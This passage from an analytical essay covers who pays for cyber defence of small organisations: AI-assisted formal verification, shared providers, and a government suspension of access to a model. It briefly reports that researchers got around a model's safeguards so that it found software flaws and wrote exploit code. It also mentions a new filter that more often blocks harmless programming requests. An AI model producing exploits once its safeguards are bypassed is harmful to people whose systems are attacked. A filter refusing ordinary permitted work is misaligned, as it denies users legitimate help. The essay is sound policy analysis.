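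Varian also adds an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender has more at stake relative to its costs, the attacker gives up. If the attacker has more, the defender has to spend as much as it can. Suppose both sides have the same costs and an attacker could take a tenth of what the users would lose, or $20.1 million. That is far less than the $201 million the users have at stake together, but far more than the $1 million the bank has at stake alone. So Breunig's objection holds if each user considers only its own losses, and fails if somebody pays on behalf of all of them.

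In practice, even the bank may not pay. When Heartbleed was discovered, OpenSSL's foundation was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, although large banks and technology companies depended on its code. In Varian's model, users know what they could lose, but many companies probably didn't know they were relying on a few overworked programmers.

The weakest-link case is worse for everyone. If the bank and one bakery can both log in to the same network and an attacker needs to breach only the less protected of the two, the bank gains nothing by spending more than the bakery. Both stop at 0.7 units, and the chance of an attack is 50%. Varian doesn't let one party pay for another's effort, but in this example the bank would gain by doing so. Buying 3.9 units for each of them would cost the bank about $78,000 and reduce its expected loss from $500,000 to $20,000.

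Varian also shows that when users' costs vary, adding users helps if security depends on their combined effort, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. But if security depends on the weakest link, adding users hurts, because the group is also more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive.

The law may need to treat the cases differently too. Varian finds that when efforts add up, a court can get the right amount of work by making whoever can prevent failures most cheaply pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. In the weakest-link case, he finds that the court needs to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it. A certificate such as Cyber Essentials could provide such a standard. Fining volunteers who give their code away would probably just make them stop.

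AI companies may now be able to search for flaws most cheaply, since they run their own models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces the free scans that curl's maintainers tried. It reports that on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the best models' success rate rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure or users' security, and new projects don't usually qualify. Anthropic also designed the service for maintainers who already keep up with reports of serious flaws, so the most overstretched volunteers may get the least from it.

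Charities could fill some of the gaps. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that they should pay to harden basic open-source software, and also commercial products whose makers have too little reason to secure them, such as the software that small banks and hospitals use.

### What a proof guarantees

A search for flaws can miss one, however long it continues. *Formal verification* removes that doubt for the properties it covers by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Someone has to write the specification and a model of how the computer carries out each instruction. The proof then shows that every run the model allows will meet the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

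Suppose a routine copies a message into a reserved space in memory, one byte at a time. A tester might try a thousand messages, but a proof would cover every possible message. It would show that the routine starts writing at a position inside the space, and that after each byte it either stops or moves to another position inside the space. The routine can therefore never write outside it.

The value of a proof depends on which property it proves. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) distinguishes between safety, which rules out errors such as writing to the wrong part of memory, and functional correctness, which means that the code does the same thing as a reference description. An attacker might take over a machine that runs unsafe code, or read messages that a functionally incorrect program encrypted wrongly. A safety proof would have ruled out Heartbleed, because the flaw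 made OpenSSL read past the end of a message.

For decades, proving ordinary software correct cost too much. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose developers proved it functionally correct in 2009. That took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel had 8,700 lines of code, so Brendan (2026), in *Leanstral and the Economics of Proof*, puts the effort at half a working day per line. At $75 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the project would cost $3 million, or about $345 a line. At that rate, verifying a 10,000-line booking website would cost nearly $3.5 million. Spread over a million users, that would be about $3.50 each, so it made sense to start with code that many people share.

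People wrote almost all of seL4's proofs by hand. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimated that verified code already cost at most two or three times as much as ordinary code, and named automatic proof writing as one way to close the gap.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. In the examples of the 50-person firm's security bill and the curl project, people spent most of their time checking what AI had produced. With an AI-written proof, they have to read only the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

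### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. The libraries were all set up for Google's OSS-Fuzz service, so each already had small test programs that feed it random data and check for crashes.

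The researchers turned those tests into statements to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The core of a proof checker called Rocq verified the proofs. They cover the compiled programs that the machine runs, not the source code, so users don't have to trust that the compiler translated the code correctly.

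The proofs are enormous. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines, and about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is 33 lines per instruction. (Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines, perhaps by counting differently.)

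Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. If all 15 people named on the announcement had worked on it full-time for four weeks, they would have spent about 60 person-weeks, or half a week per library. This estimate leaves out the tokens and the earlier work on Theorem's tools. Comparing it with the effort for seL4 also isn't fair, because seL4's developers proved that the kernel behaved correctly, while most of these proofs show only that a library doesn't crash. Still, no organisation could have paid people to write 180 million lines of proof by hand.

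Trying to prove that a program has no errors is also a good way to find them. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One bug, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a reserved area of memory. If Claude had to change the code to finish a proof, the proof applies only to the changed version. Users don't benefit until the maintainers accept and release the change, and each change adds to the queue of patches that volunteers already face.

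The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers the 239 test programs, so a part of a library that no test program calls may still have flaws.
- The researchers modelled each program as running on its own with a fixed amount of memory, in a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time. Many real programs do several things at once.
- The proofs don't cover faulty hardware, or libraries that a program loads only when it runs.
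- The compiled programs were for RISC-V chips, while most office computers use x86 chips and most phones use Arm ones.

Strictly speaking, the proofs don't apply to the copy of a library on a dental practice's computer. The practice still benefits from the fixes, because a flaw in the source code usually affects every type of chip.

Other groups are already working on some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on an x86 chip, which is much harder to model than RISC-V. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of security properties for the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal as it runs on Arm chips. These properties go well beyond the absence of crashes and include a guarantee that someone who steals a user's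 current keys can't read earlier messages.

The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and chip descriptions that people have to trust. If an expert can review 200 of these lines an hour, reviewing them all would take 130 hours and cost about $9,750 at $75 an hour. That would be expensive for a small firm, but one careful reader can review them for every Signal user.

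The best candidates for proof are small programs that rarely change and have a clear specification. Regehr gives cryptography and compression libraries as examples. Verified Garbage (2026) describes an experimental cryptography library written entirely by AI and released in late November. It has proofs for every algorithm in a popular Python library and runs on six kinds of chip.

Larger programs are harder to verify. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, nobody has verified the version of seL4 that uses several processor cores, because researchers still lack good ways to reason about programs that do many things at once. The analysis also warns that people may not adopt verified code, and recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the start how users will get them. Proving existing code correct avoids much of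 the adoption problem, because users can keep the program they have.

### What proofs leave out

A proof is only as good as its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how a programmer at Anthropic asked Claude to formalise some code and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the code is correct, because Claude also wrote the specification it checked the code against. They expect that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty will lie in writing the right specification.

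Flaws can also lie in code that the proof doesn't cover. According to *Who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents wrote and verified a compression library called lean-zip. Mason (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reports that testers ran it 105 million times and found no memory errors in the library's own code. They did find two bugs outside the proofs, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that the library needs to run. The runtime bug may matter more, since other programs written in the same language rely on the same runtime.

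Users may not know what a guarantee covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptography libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that it had always explained to its customers what it verified and what it assumed, but it also announced that it was revising its documentation to make the limits clearer. A town council that sees "verified" on a product can't be expected to work out which parts the proofs cover.

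Proofs also don't protect against users' mistakes. A verified login page will admit a thief who has the right password. A verified file server will show its contents to everyone if its owner sets it to public. No proof can stop an office manager from paying a fake invoice. Most of the attacks on smaller organisations in Verizon's data didn't exploit a software flaw, so they would still work if proofs removed every flaw. Attackers who had relied on flaws would probably switch to methods that don't need them.

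### What earlier free defences achieved

Several earlier defences were free, and small organisations could use them without any skill. Nobody ran them as controlled experiments, so other changes may explain some of the results. The results still give some idea of how many small users a shared defence reaches and how attackers respond.

Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit that has given websites free encryption certificates since December 2015. Website owners previously had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt automated all of this, and many hosting companies turned it on for their customers, so a bakery could get an encrypted website without asking for one. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% to about 80% in five years. Browser makers also contributed to the rise by labelling unencrypted sites as not secure.

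Encryption stops people on the same network from reading what a customer types, but it doesn't show that the website is honest. Criminals can get free certificates too. According to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, the share of phishing sites that used encryption rose from about one in twenty at the end of 2016 to more than four in five by the end of 2020. This made customers who had learned to look for the padlock easier to fool.

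Automatic updates reach small users in the same way. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros in Office files from the internet. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals had long used them to infect computers. The security company Proofpoint found that the use of macros in malicious email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021, when Microsoft announced the first of these restrictions, and June 2022. Over the same period, criminals' use of other file types, such as disk images and shortcuts, rose by about 175%. So the defence worked, but many attackers had switched methods before most users had it.

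Microsoft has also included antivirus software in Windows, on by default, since 2012. By 2019 it was protecting more than half of all Windows computers. In Microsoft's data from 2012, computers without up-to-date antivirus software were about 5.5 times as likely to be infected as those with it. This probably overstates the benefit, because people who neglect antivirus software tend to neglect other precautions too.

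Attackers adapted by relying less on malicious software. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reports that 79% of the intrusions it detected in 2024 involved no malware, up from 40% in 2019. The attackers often logged in with stolen passwords and used tools already on the computer. CrowdStrike's customers include many large companies, so the share may differ for small ones.

The British government's Active Cyber Defence programme, run by the NCSC, includes a service that gets hosting companies to remove fraudulent websites, which protects even people who have never heard of the service. In its first year, the typical lifetime of a site impersonating the government fell from 42 hours to 10. The share of the world's visible phishing sites hosted in Britain fell from just over 5% to just over 3%, but some criminals may have moved to foreign hosts, from which they could still reach British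 victims.

Far fewer organisations use the parts of the programme that they have to sign up for. By 2025, about 13,000 had joined Early Warning, a free service that alerts them to signs of an attack. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so even if every member were one of these businesses, fewer than one in a hundred would have joined.

The US agency CISA has had similar trouble reaching small organisations. It offers free weekly scans of the systems an organisation exposes to the internet, and 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations had enrolled by August 2024. The United States has almost twice that many school districts alone. CISA says participants typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. But there is no comparison group, and organisations that volunteer for scans are probably more eager than most to fix security problems. Nobody seems to have measured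 whether attackers moved to organisations that hadn't enrolled.

Cheap AI could make scans like these much more thorough. But to benefit, a dental practice has to hear about a scan, sign up for it, and find someone who understands the report. When Microsoft blocked macros, the practice only had to leave automatic updates on.

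## If large providers protect small actors, do those actors stay independent?

Most small organisations get their strongest protection from someone larger, such as a cloud host, a security firm or the maker of their software. Buying protection is much cheaper than building their own, and for a bakery the loss of independence is probably minor. It matters more for anyone who might come into conflict with the provider, or with the government the provider has to obey.

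### How a provider lowers the price

A business that moves its data to a cloud provider's servers can expect the same standard of defence there as a large corporation, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026). Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the report, and Google sells cloud hosting. Still, the claim is plausible for the servers, because the provider patches them for all its customers at once. CSIS expects the customer's connection to the cloud to remain a weak point in some cases.

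Small firms can save money on monitoring by sharing an analyst through a provider. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes 8,736 hours a year, which costs about $655,000 at $75 an hour. A 50-person firm would pay $13,100 per employee for that. But in the firm's security bill, only five alerts a day needed a person, for ten minutes each, so the analyst would be busy for 50 minutes a day. A provider could give the same analyst the alerts of about 29 such firms and charge each of them about $23,000 a year, or $455 per employee. The firm's bill already included about that much for checking alerts, so it would get round-the-clock monitoring for roughly the same money.

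Better AI would lower the price further but make it harder to be a small provider. Suppose AI dismisses so many false alarms that only one alert every two days needs a person. One analyst can then cover about 290 firms, at a cost of $46 per employee. A provider with only 29 customers still pays the analyst's full wage, so its cost per customer is ten times as high.

If the provider charges twice its cost, the minimum size at which a firm like this one can afford protection falls from 65 staff to 36. For a firm that writes no software, it falls from 17 to about 10. Meanwhile, the number of employees a provider must protect to keep one analyst busy has risen from about 1,400 to 14,000.

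AI might also remove one of the usual limits on a company's size. Companies tend to stop growing when coordinating more people costs more than it saves. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) argues that copies of one AI, all serving the same chief executive, would avoid most of that cost because they wouldn't have conflicting aims or need anyone to check on them. In the cost formula with the extra term *dn* for complications, dividing *d* by 100 makes the cheapest size ten times larger. Dai meant AI that could do every job in a company, so the argument applies only partly to a security firm whose AI sorts alerts.

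Basic security software is already cheap. In 2025, Microsoft charged small firms $3 per user a month for Defender for Business, and CrowdStrike's cheapest package cost about $60 per device a year, though neither price included an analyst.

A few companies dominate cloud hosting. In mid-2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 63% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, according to the market researcher Synergy. The same year, Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year.

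### When the provider makes a mistake

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed and couldn't restart properly. CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of the operating system, which makes it hard for attackers to disable but also means a mistake can stop the whole machine. The company withdrew the update after about 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. An office with no technician would have had to find one while many others were also looking.

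Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage among the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Affected companies lost $44 million on average, which implies that the outage hit about 120 of them. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each and manufacturers $6 million. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it benefits if people take outages seriously. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for small firms.

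CrowdStrike offered customers about $60 million in credits to stay with the company, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The credits equalled about 1% of the large companies' estimated losses. Most customers seem to have stayed, since CrowdStrike's annual revenue rose from about $3.1 billion before the outage to $4.8 billion two years later. They either still thought the product was worth having or found it too much trouble to leave.

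Attackers who get into a provider can also reach its customers, as happened with Microsoft's email service in 2023. Hackers linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, in some cases for at least six weeks. The customers couldn't have prevented this, however good their passwords were.

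The US State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid extra for detailed records of who opened which messages. A dental practice on a cheaper plan wouldn't have had those records. Microsoft later included such records for more customers at no extra charge. So small and large customers shared the same servers but didn't get quite the same protection until a large one found the problem.

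Despite these failures, most small organisations would probably run their own email worse than a large provider does, and their break-ins would rarely make the news. Sharing a provider probably means fewer failures, but each failure affects many organisations at once.

### When a government orders the provider to stop

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, Outlook Business reports. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

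The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

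Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved, also thought the findings weren't unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of government-approved US organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

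Allied governments had little influence over any of this. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to negotiate with both the White House and Anthropic. Accounts differ on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access it already had or only an invitation. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout, and outsiders couldn't tell how Anthropic had decided who would keep it.

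The halt probably did little harm to most small firms. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other models still worked. A firm that scans its code four times a year could wait 19 days or scan with Opus 4.8. A firm that relied on Fable 5 to investigate alerts and had no substitute would have had more trouble. At 20 alerts a day and ten minutes per alert, it would have had to spend about 63 hours checking 380 alerts by hand. Losing email or hosting for 19 days could put a firm out of business.

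Switching to another American developer might not have helped anyone who needed the best model. That same month, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, Axios reported. A second supplier protects a customer if the first goes bankrupt or has a technical fault, but not if both have to obey the same government.

### Can a small group keep its share of influence?

Paul Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses whether people could hold their own against AI systems with different aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them similar influence. This influence has to be flexible, so that the group can later use it for whatever it turns out to want.

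In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing against an AI that wants only paperclips. Both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually make with them. Neither has an advantage, so a group that starts with 1% of the resources should end up with about 1%.

Defence doesn't change each group's share of total wealth if its cost is proportional to what the group owns. For example, if every group spends 1% of its wealth on defence each year, they all grow a little more slowly. A fixed cost does change the shares, because it takes a larger percentage of a smaller group's wealth.

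In an invented example, a small group owns $10 million and a large one owns $990 million. Both earn 10% a year, and each must spend $400,000 a year on defence. The small group grows by 6% in the first year and the large one by almost 10%. After 20 years, the small group's share has fallen from 1% to 0.66%, although it copied the large group exactly. A group that starts with less than $4 million can't cover the cost from its earnings and shrinks until it has nothing.

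Security has costs like this because small groups run the same software as large ones. In the earlier example of a program with 20 flaws, holding off a strong attacker took 19 units of searching, regardless of who owned the program. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that extra spending helps attackers first, so small conflicts differ from large ones in more than size.

Carlsmith distinguishes failures of the strategy-stealing assumption from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. All sides in an arms race would gain from an agreement to stop. But if a fixed cost holds back the small group, the large group gains share and may have no reason to help. The exception is a large group that depends on the small one's security, like the bank that shared a network with a bakery.

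Renting defence prevents most of the loss in the small group's share. If the group can rent defence for $50,000 a year instead of spending $400,000, its share after 20 years is 0.96%. The minimum size a group needs to survive falls from $4 million to $500,000.

But renting doesn't fully preserve flexible influence, because the provider can affect what the group does with its resources. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. In his example, parents hire a security guard for their children, and the guard does the work but the parents' values direct it. This depends on the guard taking orders only from the parents. In June 2026, Anthropic disagreed with the US order but had to obey it, so the government could in effect withdraw the protection that Anthropic's customers were renting.

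A small group can judge the trade by estimating the average yearly cost of being cut off. Renting saves the group $350,000 a year. If a cut-off would cost it $2 million and happened once in 20 years, the average cost would be $100,000 a year, so renting would still be the better choice. This reasoning is reasonable for a bakery, because being cut off would just be bad luck.

For a dissident newspaper or a foreign ministry, the average loss from being cut off greatly understates the risk, because a provider or its government is most likely to cut off an opponent during a conflict, when the opponent most needs its defences. The strategy-stealing assumption is about groups that compete for influence, and these are the groups for which rented defence is least reliable.

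In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai raised the further problem that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. A town council can't copy a bank's security department for the same reason. Renting protection from a provider lets the council use a strategy it doesn't understand, but it then has to trust the provider's account of how well the strategy works.

### What limits a provider's power

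People rely on specialists for nearly everything. Large organisations depend on providers too, as the airlines and the State Department did. A bakery that relies on a miller for flour stays independent mainly because it can buy flour elsewhere.

How far this is true of security depends on the cost of switching. Suppose that moving to a rival takes a 50-person firm 40 hours of skilled work, at a total cost of $3,000. Over a three-year contract, the current provider can charge up to $20 more per employee per year than the rival before the firm saves money by switching. If the firm's records are in a format that only the current provider can read, and moving them would cost $30,000, that limit rises to $200 per employee per year.

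Rules on portable data limit what a provider can charge, even if few customers ever move. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for it. Customers still have to rebuild systems that rely on features specific to their old provider. Britain's competition authority blamed both fees and technical barriers for the low rate of switching there.

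Open-weight models limit the power of AI developers more directly, since nobody can recall a copy that a user has downloaded. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), argues that small open models, especially several working together, are already as good as the best closed ones. AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, which suggests that he overstates their ability in cybersecurity. But a defender who loses access to the best model would still have a fairly recent one. Many hosts can offer the same open-weight model, so a small firm that rents one doesn't depend much on any single host.

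An open-weight model can replace a scanner, but not a cloud company's servers and overnight staff or a software maker's updates. Cloud hosts will therefore probably keep their power longer than AI developers will.

European governments have started to treat some kinds of dependence as more dangerous than others. The EU has proposed measures to reduce its reliance on American technology, partly because it fears being cut off, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The think tank's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) considers full independence neither achievable nor practical. It expects Europe to move national security data to its own systems and leave commerce on American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency, for example, is replacing the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. This division makes sense if the main danger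 is a conflict with Washington, which is a bigger worry for an intelligence agency than for a small business.

### Who should pay

CSIS wants Congress to fund defence for small and medium-sized businesses, open-source projects and local utilities, because they lack money, urgency and expertise. It also wants technology companies to contribute money, experts and free tools. For open source, it suggests a nonprofit that would pool technical knowledge and provide steady funding while leaving projects independent.

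The cost depends heavily on whom the government helps. Giving each of the 14,000 US school districts $56,800, the 50-person firm's whole bill, would cost about $800 million a year. Giving $1,000 to each of the country's 33.2 million small businesses would cost $33 billion. Hardening the software these organisations share would cost far less per organisation and would reach businesses that never apply for a grant.

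Two of CSIS's other proposals would help small buyers without paying them anything. The government would set minimum security requirements for the software it buys, and anyone who buys the same products would benefit. A new research centre would collect reports of breaches and publish a quarterly scorecard of secure software and AI models. A dental practice could then compare products without understanding them, provided companies reported their breaches honestly.

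*Supplier liability* would make providers pay for the harm their mistakes cause, but contracts now usually prevent this. When Delta Air Lines claimed $500 million for the CrowdStrike outage, CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. A court let most of Delta's case go ahead in 2025, but a small firm could rarely afford such a lawsuit. New EU rules, which apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, make software makers liable for some kinds of damage even when they weren't careless. Only individuals can claim, though, so a small business can't recover lost sales under them.

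A large provider might be able to afford full liability. If CrowdStrike caused an outage once every 20 years, and each one cost the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated, the average cost would be $270 million a year, or about 6% of its revenue. But each $5.4 billion bill would fall due at once, and it would be more than the company's annual revenue. A small security firm would find it much harder to insure against such a bill, so strict liability could drive small providers out of the market and leave customers with less choice.

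*Insurance* lets a small firm swap a rare large loss for a regular small payment. It works badly when everyone's losses come from the same event. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. If their risks are independent, an insurer pays about ten claims a year, and a $1,500 annual premium from each firm covers them in most years. If all 1,000 use one provider and fail together, the insurer pays nothing for decades and then owes $100 million in a day.

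Insurers limit what they would owe in such a disaster. Parametrix expected policies to cover only 10% to 20% of the large companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, because many policies had low limits or large deductibles. Gorelick (2024) reported that the brokerage Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube also expected most of the losses to be uninsured. Even customers with cover may wait a long time for payment, and a small business such as a bakery might not survive the wait. United Airlines was still suing one insurer over a $5 million share of its claim two years after the outage, although seven others had paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

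*Public provision* means the government itself defends small organisations, as Britain's NCSC does when it gets fraudulent websites removed. Nobody has to make a profit, and citizens can vote against a government that abuses its position or take it to court. But the service depends on politics. Axios reported that the Trump administration had sidelined CISA, the agency that offers free scans, and that several cybersecurity officials had left the White House. A government also has interests of its own, which matters when it protects a newspaper that investigates it.

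Money spent on shared software probably does the most to keep small actors independent. A firm with a subsidised subscription loses that protection when the subsidy ends, but it keeps any patch it has installed. Shared software helps much less when a water utility's pumps run on an old, unusual control system. CSIS expects upgrades to such systems to be expensive and to need custom work, so the utility needs a grant and an engineer to do the work on site.
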